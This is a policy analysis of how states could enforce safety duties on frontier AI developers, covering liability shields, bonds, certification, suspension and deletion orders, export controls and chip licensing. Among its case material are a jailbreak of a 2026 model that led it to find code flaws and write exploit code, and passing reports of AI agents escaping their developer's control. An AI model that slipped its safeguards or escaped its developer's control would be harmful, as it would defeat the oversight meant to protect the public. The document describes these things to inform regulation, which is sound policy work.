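A state can also reward developers for submitting to checks, and withdraw the reward if they fail. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding them with protection from tort liability, the law under which injured people sue for damages. A private body, authorised and overseen by government, would check whether developers that chose to join met a heightened standard of care. Nobody could sue those developers in tort over a customer's misuse of their models, but the private body could withdraw this protection from a developer that stopped complying.

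Here the developer has to satisfy the certifier to keep the benefit, so the state does not have to prove a breach. The certifier can also ask for internal records as a condition of membership, and it needs no legal right of inspection because the developer has agreed to this condition. Ball would regulate the company as a whole, including models it uses only in-house.

The penalty is the loss of protection from lawsuits, so its size depends on the lawsuits the developer expects. If a developer thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a $5 billion judgment over customer misuse, the protection is worth about $50 million a year to it. It might leave the scheme if it could earn more than that by breaking the certifier's rules. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection laws, so losing it would not affect those claims. The protection would also hurt victims,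 who could not sue a certified developer even if its model had helped somebody injure them.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The act creates a framework for private "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models and systems. On the same day he signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The version of SB 813 introduced in 2025 would have given certified developers an advantage in some injury lawsuits. StateScoop mentions no such protection in the signed act, nor any duty on developers to hire a verifier. If the act contains neither, losing a verifier's approval would mainly damage a developer's reputation.

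The EU offers a weaker benefit. The Future of Life Institute notes that signing the EU's Code of Practice does not create a presumption that a developer complies with the AI Act. But the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. A developer that breaks the Code may lose that trust and face broader questions from the Commission.

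### Money posted in advance

A bond is money, or a guarantee from a financial firm, that a company provides before it starts a risky activity and loses if a defined event occurs. It ensures the money is available even if the company goes bankrupt, which helps when the harm could exceed its assets. It also removes the long wait for payment, because the state already holds the money and the company has to argue for its return.

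American coal companies have to post bonds to cover the cost of restoring land after mining, and oil and gas companies post them for plugging wells. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape such costs through bankruptcy. Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. AI developers might respond similarly, which would make the industry safer but also more concentrated.

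Bonds fail when they are too small. The US Government Accountability Office (2019) found that bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land averaged about $2,100 per well, while restoring a site could cost from $20,000 to $145,000. Regulators have also let large coal companies guarantee restoration costs on the strength of their own finances. Such a guarantee is worth least when the company files for bankruptcy, as several did in 2015 and 2016.

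The event that makes a developer lose its bond matters as much as the bond's size. A bond lost only after a catastrophe does not penalize skipped tests that cause no harm. A bond lost for failing to file an assessment by a fixed date is much easier to enforce. If a breach is worth $50 million to the developer and the chance of detection is 10%, a penalty has to be $500 million to deter it. If missing the filing triggers the loss, a bond slightly above $50 million is enough, provided the developer does not file a false assessment instead.

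Under compulsory insurance, the insurer pays, so the requirement deters a developer only if careless companies pay higher premiums or cannot get cover. But an insurer can demand to see test results and security plans before it sells a policy, so a law requiring insurance may give insurers some of the access that officials lack. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any plant exceeds that cover, which gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Gabriel Weil proposes compulsory insurance for AI developers in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with the required cover depending on how dangerous a system's capabilities are.

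Nuclear insurers can study decades of reactor operation, but AI insurers would have little comparable data. They might charge more because of this uncertainty, or exclude the worst disasters from cover. Excluding those disasters would leave victims without cover when they most needed it.

### A missing assessment of an in-house model

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires it to assess every model for catastrophic risk before staff use the model extensively. In February 2027 the company finishes a model that speeds up the company's research. Staff start using it at once without the assessment, and the company never releases it. New York's new testing centre at Binghamton University would not find the omission because, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, it can study only what companies disclose publicly.

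The quarterly report might not reveal the missing assessment either. The RAISE Act requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use. A developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarise, so it could leave the model out and argue that its filing was complete. The developer would still have broken its own framework, but the state would not know. If it claimed to have assessed every model in use, the state could punish it for making a false statement. The EU could ask about the model, but the developer would reply that the AI Act does not cover a model it has never put on the European market.

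Permission to use a model in-house could expire after 90 days if the developer has not filed an assessment. Failure to file would then be a breach that the state could detect from its own records, provided they showed that the model existed. The same is true of a bond that the developer forfeits when an assessment is overdue.

Certification would probably help most. An officer asked to certify that "every model in internal use has been assessed as our framework requires" would have to ask the research teams for a list of those models. If an assessment was missing, somebody would have to do it, admit that it hadn't been done, or lie to her in writing. If the officer learned the truth and signed anyway, she would risk prosecution, and several employees would know that the certification was false.

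Under Ball's proposal, a certifier could ask for the same list and withdraw protection from the whole company. Losing protection for the in-house model alone would matter little, since that model has no customers to misuse it. Under SB 813, a verifier the company hired could discover the missing assessment, but the company might lose only the verifier's approval.

New York could close most of these gaps by changing its form to require a list of every model above a set level of computing power, including those used only in-house, with the date of each assessment or the word "none". A developer that had skipped an assessment would then have to disclose that or lie about a specific fact. A developer could still leave a model off the list, but it would have to hide the omission from everyone who used the model.

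### Objections and replies

In the United States, a company cannot use the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination to withhold its records, because the privilege protects people but not corporations. Some critics will still say that compulsory reports make companies confess to crimes. An employee who holds records for the company must hand them over even if they incriminate him. He can refuse to testify about his own conduct, and an officer could refuse to sign a certificate if an honest one would expose her to prosecution. The company would then have to find somebody else to sign or accept the penalty for a missing certificate. EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and documents from a company but cannot force it to admit an infringement.

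A more serious worry is that these penalties would punish honest uncertainty. Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, and experts disagree about what the existing tests show. If the law required officers to certify that a model is safe, careful officers would refuse and be replaced by reckless ones. The law should instead require officers to certify what the company did and found, and let them answer "we do not know" when that is true. It can still bar use of the model until the company knows more. The good-faith exceptions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act protect companies that make honest mistakes, but they also help companies that avoided looking for problems. Britain's reasonable-steps test handles such avoidance better because a manager who chose not to ask can still be liable.

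Companies can also meet a paperwork requirement without reducing any risk. The European Chemicals Agency has found important safety information missing from most of the registration files it has checked in detail, although it tends to choose files that look suspect. Even a complete file can describe a weak test. The usual remedy is to examine a random sample thoroughly, as the researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat. This requires access to the underlying test records, so these measures reduce the need for inspection but don't remove it.

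Certifiers may compete for clients by being lenient. Ball wants several private bodies to compete on cost and technical standards, and proposes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. That is only partly reassuring, since Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts. The pressure to be lenient could be worse in AI because there are so few frontier developers, and a certifier with three clients would lose a third of its income if one left for a more lenient rival.

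Government can threaten to revoke a lenient certifier's authorisation, but officials might hesitate because the developers it had certified would lose their protection through no fault of their own. Assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would remove most of the incentive to please clients. It would also remove the competition that Ball considers essential. Giving up that competition is probably worthwhile for a check on catastrophic risk, because a developer choosing its own certifier has little reason to prefer the one most likely to find a problem.

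## Orders to suspend, withdraw or delete a model

A developer can keep running the model that caused the trouble after paying a fine or losing its certifier's approval. An authority needs an order to stop the model. The order can last three days or be permanent, and the authority should require stronger evidence when a mistaken order would be harder to undo.

| Order | Legal basis | Evidence to demand | What outsiders can check | If the order was a mistake |
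|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary suspension | Article 93 of the EU AI Act; US export-control law, used once; federal bills | A credible warning of serious danger | Whether the public service has stopped | Access returns within a day, but lost sales do not |
| Withdrawal from the market | Article 93; federal bills | Proof of a breach or a serious risk, after hearing the developer | Whether anybody still offers the model | The developer can relaunch, though customers may have left |
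| Loss of a licence | Bills and proposals only | Proof that the developer broke a condition of the licence | Whether the developer still sells its models | The developer gets its licence back, perhaps after months |
| Deletion | US settlements over misused personal data; proposals | Near certainty, and a reason why a milder order would not do | Very little | Only a new training run can replace the model, unless a copy survives |

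Compliance is easiest to check when the model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to its servers. If the developer switches the model off, customers notice within minutes, and a regulator can confirm it with an ordinary account. But outsiders cannot see whether the developer's own staff still use the model. They could keep using it to write code or train its successor, which may be worth more to the company than the lost sales.

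A regulator can order a developer to take down a model's published weights, but the order does not remove copies on other people's machines. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls only work where physical chokepoints exist, as they do for goods with serial numbers. This is right for published weights but too strong for closed models, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint.

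### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The article calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply and recall as getting a system back from its users or disabling it. It does not define the terms separately for models, but the same meanings presumably apply.

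The article lets the Commission require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, it sets no such condition for withdrawal or recall, which only have to be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the EU's general principle of proportionality should make up for the missing condition, because the Commission would have to explain to a court why a milder measure was not enough. The court could also suspend the order while it heard the case.

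The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office, can start a faster process with an alert about a dangerous model. If a majority of the panel's members back the alert, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute.

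The Commission is not known to have used Article 93 by early December 2026. If it used the article to have a closed model withdrawn from the EU market, it could check from any computer in the EU that the model was no longer available. The model would remain available elsewhere, so a determined user in Paris could still reach it by disguising their location.

### How the government shut down Claude Fable 5

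The United States has no equivalent of Article 93, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to force two models offline. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of such controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government had not objected.

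Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

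On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new release. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, but did not ban them outright. It warned of civil and criminal penalties. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from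 the ordinary rules on agency hearings and judicial review.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A billing address does not show a user's citizenship, and many businesses build the model into their own software, so one account may serve thousands of people with whom Anthropic has no contact. The only sure way to exclude every foreign national that evening was to cut off all users. Officials may well have wanted this result, since they had already asked for both models to be taken down.

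### Whether using a model counts as an export

American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Using Fable 5 probably does not fit this description. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or source code. The Bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

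The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. According to the essay, this possibility should not make a chatbot's answers a deemed export, because the rules also exempt compiled software, which a patient engineer can turn back into source code.

The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Lawfare nonetheless found the legal framework "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI disagreed, telling Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

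### Two accounts of the evidence

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities.

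Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

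Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

Officials mainly blamed Anthropic's attitude. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.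 Fox also reported that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, whereas Anthropic found the opposite.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on "a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Commerce Department, does such assessments. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

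Both sides agree that somebody got past the safeguards. They disagree about whether this gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic's case is stronger. Anthropic had a stake in the answer, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report can repeat the comparison. As far as is known, the government has not published its evaluation.

The government's best argument rests on how dangerous Mythos was, not on that one jailbreak. An official told Axios that Mythos was above a level of danger that other companies' models had not reached. If so, Mythos was more dangerous than the models in Anthropic's comparison, so even a small hole in its safeguards was a reason to worry about larger ones.

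### How access returned

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Two days later, members of the House asked Lutnick in a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), what criteria his department was using and who could decide to restore access. On 26 June the government let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

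Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that his letter contains no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. So although the suspension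 was technically easy to reverse, Anthropic did not regain the position it had held on 11 June.

### Acting on thin evidence

The suspension order enforced no published safety duty. Officials are not known to have claimed that Anthropic had broken SB 53 or its own safety framework. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that they complained it had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June, but that order is voluntary and expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing". The suspension was therefore not strictly a penalty for a breach, and a developer could not have avoided it by obeying the law.

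Other developers noticed, and OpenAI initially limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

It can still be right to suspend a model on thin evidence. Let q be the chance that a warning is correct, H the harm a suspension would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the suspension to the developer and its customers. The suspension is worthwhile if

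q × H ≥ C

Suppose a model is worth $20 million a day to its users and sellers combined, and the warning is 30% likely to be right, as in the earlier example of a weak signal. A three-day suspension costs $60 million, so it is justified if it would prevent at least $200 million of harm if the warning is right. An 18-day suspension costs $360 million, which raises that threshold to $1.2 billion. An authority can therefore act quickly on a doubtful warning, provided it also checks the warning quickly.

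The obvious check in June was to give older models the same tasks, which should take days at most. It would have been fairer to suspend Fable 5 for 72 hours, give Anthropic the evidence in writing and let the order expire unless a judge extended it. The officials might still have won an extension, but they would have had to explain why the older models' results did not settle the matter.

Drastic reactions to a warning can also discourage later ones. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their company had "snitched". A business that depends on a model will hesitate to report a flaw if the government may respond by switching the model off, while a rival of the developer has a strong incentive to report one.

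### Proposals for a power to block models

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 proposes letting governments block or deter the release of a model that poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with each repeat violation.

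Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft bill and shown it to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's power to stop a model as much narrower. The government could use it only if a model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

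Under this bill Lutnick could not have closed Fable 5 by letter, which is presumably one reason Anthropic likes it. Involving a judge would be an improvement on what happened in June. But the power could not be used against a developer that skipped every test its framework required until somebody showed that its model was dangerous, and the skipped tests would have been the best evidence of that. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The June framework listed AI that automates its own research among the catastrophic risks, but Baker Botts does not include it among the grounds for stopping a model.

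Several members of Congress want a broader power. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By 4 December there were three other serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare:

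- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.
- The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of them.

Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

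It is uncertain whether these bills will pass. Democrats will control both houses from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. They will lack the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override a veto. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. But Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising what his administration already does.

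### Taking away a licence

If a developer needs a licence to operate, the authority can stop it from operating by refusing or revoking that licence. As with permissions that lapse without proof, the state then has to show only that the company is operating without a licence. The difficult decision before that is whether to revoke. American administrative law normally requires an agency to give a federal licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking the licence. There are exceptions for wilful violations and threats to public safety, so a regulator could still act at once in an emergency.

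A developer that needs approval only to release a model can use it in-house without asking anybody. The campaign group ControlAI would close this gap by licensing training. Under its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to submit a plan that included procedures for shutting the model down. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a second kind of licence.

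Data centres able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a third. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips can reach that speed, so the rule would cover many universities and ordinary companies as well as frontier laboratories.

ControlAI would also prohibit some kinds of AI, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments or improve other AI systems. If a developer broke a prohibition, the regulator could take away its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally. The American version omits the sentence on these penalties, though an AI Security Board could still order the shutdown of dangerous models.

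These triggers are very broad. Under the first version, a regulator could apparently have deleted the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face break-in, regardless of how much damage the break-in did. The ban on AI that improves AI might already cover every leading developer, since frontier models now write some of their own companies' code. A regulator that could delete almost any model would have to choose which ones to delete, and the proposal gives little guidance on how.

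The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the harshest bill before Congress. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models. A new federal department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved, and people responsible for reckless violations could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill remains in committee.

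A company that wrongly loses its licence can get it back, but its engineers and customers may have left by then. Revoking a licence also stops the company's safe models, so the authority should have stronger evidence before revoking a licence than before suspending a single model.

### Orders to destroy algorithms

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already made companies delete AI models. It argued that a company should not keep what it had built from data it obtained or used unlawfully, not that the models were dangerous. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and a law on children's online privacy.

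Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged in 2021 that the company had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they chose it, when for most users the feature was on and they could not turn it off. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to develop technology that it sold to businesses. The settlement required it to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' biometric data. It had 90 days to destroy the models and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

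In a 2022 case, the government alleged that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data without their parents' permission through Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. WW and its subsidiary paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Destroying algorithms can cost a company that depends on them far more than a fine of that size.

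The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow or accuse innocent customers. A 2023 settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same. The order covered only what came from Rite Aid's images, so a supplier could keep a general face-recognition model trained on other pictures.

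These cases are good precedents for the wording of a deletion order but weaker ones for using it against a dangerous model. All three were settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that fought it. The FTC also only had to show how the companies had obtained or used people's data, which their own privacy notices and records could largely prove. It did not have to predict what the models might do. Skipping a safety test usually does not change the data a developer trains its model on, so the FTC's argument for destroying the model does not apply, and the authority would have to argue instead that the model is too dangerous to exist.

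That argument is hard to win because suspension already prevents most of the danger. Deletion helps only if somebody might steal the suspended model, use it secretly or bring it back. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is as dangerous as the authority fears, and a 2% chance that a dangerous model would cause harm despite being suspended. Deletion then has a 0.6% chance of preventing the harm. If replacing the model would cost $500 million, deletion is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed about $83 billion. Catastrophes of that size are conceivable, but the authority should first try to reduce the 2% risk, for example by requiring better security for the weights.

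### Why nobody can prove that no copy remains

A model is a set of files. If it has a trillion weights at two bytes each, it takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive, so a dishonest employee can take a copy. Engineers also save intermediate versions during training, and cloud companies make backups, so a company that honestly tries to delete every copy can miss one.

A regulator can watch a company erase a file and can confirm that it was the right file by comparing its digital fingerprint with an earlier record, but neither step shows whether another copy exists. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik (2010) described a stronger test for small devices, called a proof of secure erasure. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then has it prove that it holds all of that data. A device that passes has no room left for what it stored before. The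 method works only if the inspector knows how much memory the device has, and it cannot rule out a copy on another device. For a frontier developer, the inspector would have to know of every drive the company owned, rented or had lent to somebody.

Deleting a model's weights may also leave behind models derived from it, such as versions adapted for other products or a successor trained on its answers. The FTC's orders covered anything developed "in whole or in part" from the data, but a similar rule for a frontier model could require a company to delete most of what it has built since. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had already released a newer face-recognition model that used none of the Ever users' data. If so, deletion did the company little harm, although outsiders could not easily check the claim.

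The FTC therefore relied on the sworn statement, backed by a right to demand more documents and question employees. Anyone who signs a false statement can be prosecuted for perjury and imprisoned for up to five years. The threat to the company is much weaker. Disobeying an FTC order can cost a little over $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure is a separate violation. If a court treated a secret copy of the model as one continuing failure, keeping it for a year would cost less than $20 million. A developer that saved $500 million by keeping the copy, with a 1% chance of being caught, would comply only if the penalty were at least $50 billion.

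A secret copy is easiest to detect when the company sells it again, because a model's distinctive mistakes and turns of phrase can identify it. If the company uses the copy only in-house, the authority would probably need an employee to report it.

Deleting a model can also destroy evidence. Finding out why OpenAI's agents escaped, for example, will require the models as well as the logs. An authority would have to finish its tests before ordering deletion, or else keep a copy, in which case the model would still exist in the authority's possession.

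## Cutting off computing power and customers

A regulator that orders a developer to stop using a model has to trust the developer to obey. It needs less trust if it works through a gatekeeper, a third party that enforces a rule by refusing to do business with those who break it. Every developer needs chips, data centres and customers, and the companies that provide access to them usually have little reason to risk a penalty to help the developer.

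The regulator puts a developer or a model on a list. A gatekeeper checks the list before it does business and refuses service if it finds a match. The regulator can punish a gatekeeper that serves a listed developer anyway.

American export controls already work this way. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven companies to its Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping China get restricted chips. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American technology to businesses on the list. Gatekeepers could do nothing until the department acted, and it was slow. According to Lau and colleagues, the department's agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

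Let m be a gatekeeper's profit from serving a listed customer, L the penalty for doing so, and d the chance that the authority finds out. The gatekeeper will refuse if

d × L ≥ m

Cloud providers and other gatekeepers are often easier to deter than developers because they earn only their usual profit on the sale, while the developer keeps the whole gain from the breach. A cloud provider that would earn $1 million from a developer has good reason to refuse its business if serving it carries a 20% chance of a $50 million penalty.

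| Point of control | What somebody must know | What nobody needs to know about the laboratory | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | Who the customer is and who owns it | What it trains and how it tests | US rule in force against companies from China and some other countries |
| Chip sales | Who buys the chips and where they go | The same | US export controls in force; location checks in a bill |
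| Chips with a renewable licence | Which chips the developer holds | What the chips compute | Proposal |
| Registered models | Which model a business is using | How the developer trained it | Proposal |
| Government contracts | Which suppliers use the developer's models | Anything about its safety work | US law, used against Anthropic |

No law now in force appears to cut off a developer's computing power for breaching a safety duty, though Avin, in *AI Regulation*, proposes that cloud providers block any developer on a sanctions list. Gatekeepers such as cloud providers would let the regulator carry out the penalty without entering the laboratory, but it would still have to prove a breach before listing a developer.

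### Refusing to rent or sell computing power

Bans on chip sales are less effective if the buyer can rent the chips instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips.

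The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

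The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of full speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies far below the scale of a frontier training run. Splitting a run among several sites should not keep a company under the threshold, because the rule counts data centres that share a workload as one. A company that only answers customers' questions could split its work more easily, since each question can go to a different site.

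Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the Bureau expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including checks on indirect ownership. If the data centre withholds this information, the Bureau presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, so a data centre that takes on a restricted customer later may need a licence too.

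Ownership records are enough for most of this. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or posts to show people, and applying that exemption requires knowing what the customer is running.

The rule may not survive a lawsuit, since the Bureau had previously treated cloud computing as outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The House has passed that bill, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), but it is not yet law.

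### Chips that need a renewable licence

A developer that owns its chips doesn't need a cloud provider, but it might need a licence to keep the chips running. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a method called offline licensing. The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) checks for a licence digitally signed by the regulator, and the chip stops working if the licence isn't up to date. The regulator could therefore disable a listed developer's chips by refusing to renew their licences, without knowing what the chips compute.

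Petrie estimates that a firmware update could let some existing chips support this within a year, and public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features. Someone with physical access to a chip could still defeat the check, though doing so on thousands of chips would be difficult and perhaps expensive.

No AI chip on the market is known to need a government licence to keep running, but companies have built parts of such a licensing system to protect their revenue. Nvidia sells software for sharing one chip among several virtual computers, and performance falls if the software cannot obtain a licence. However, an owner can run the chip without that software. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

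Controls of this kind can fail through a manufacturer's mistake. In 2021 Nvidia launched a graphics card that slowed down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

The Chip Security Act, the main bill on the subject, would help officials find chips but not switch them off. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require exported chips to have a mechanism for checking whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The department could choose among inspections of the buyer's site, statements from companies, and signals that reveal a chip's location. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips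 before the auditors arrive.

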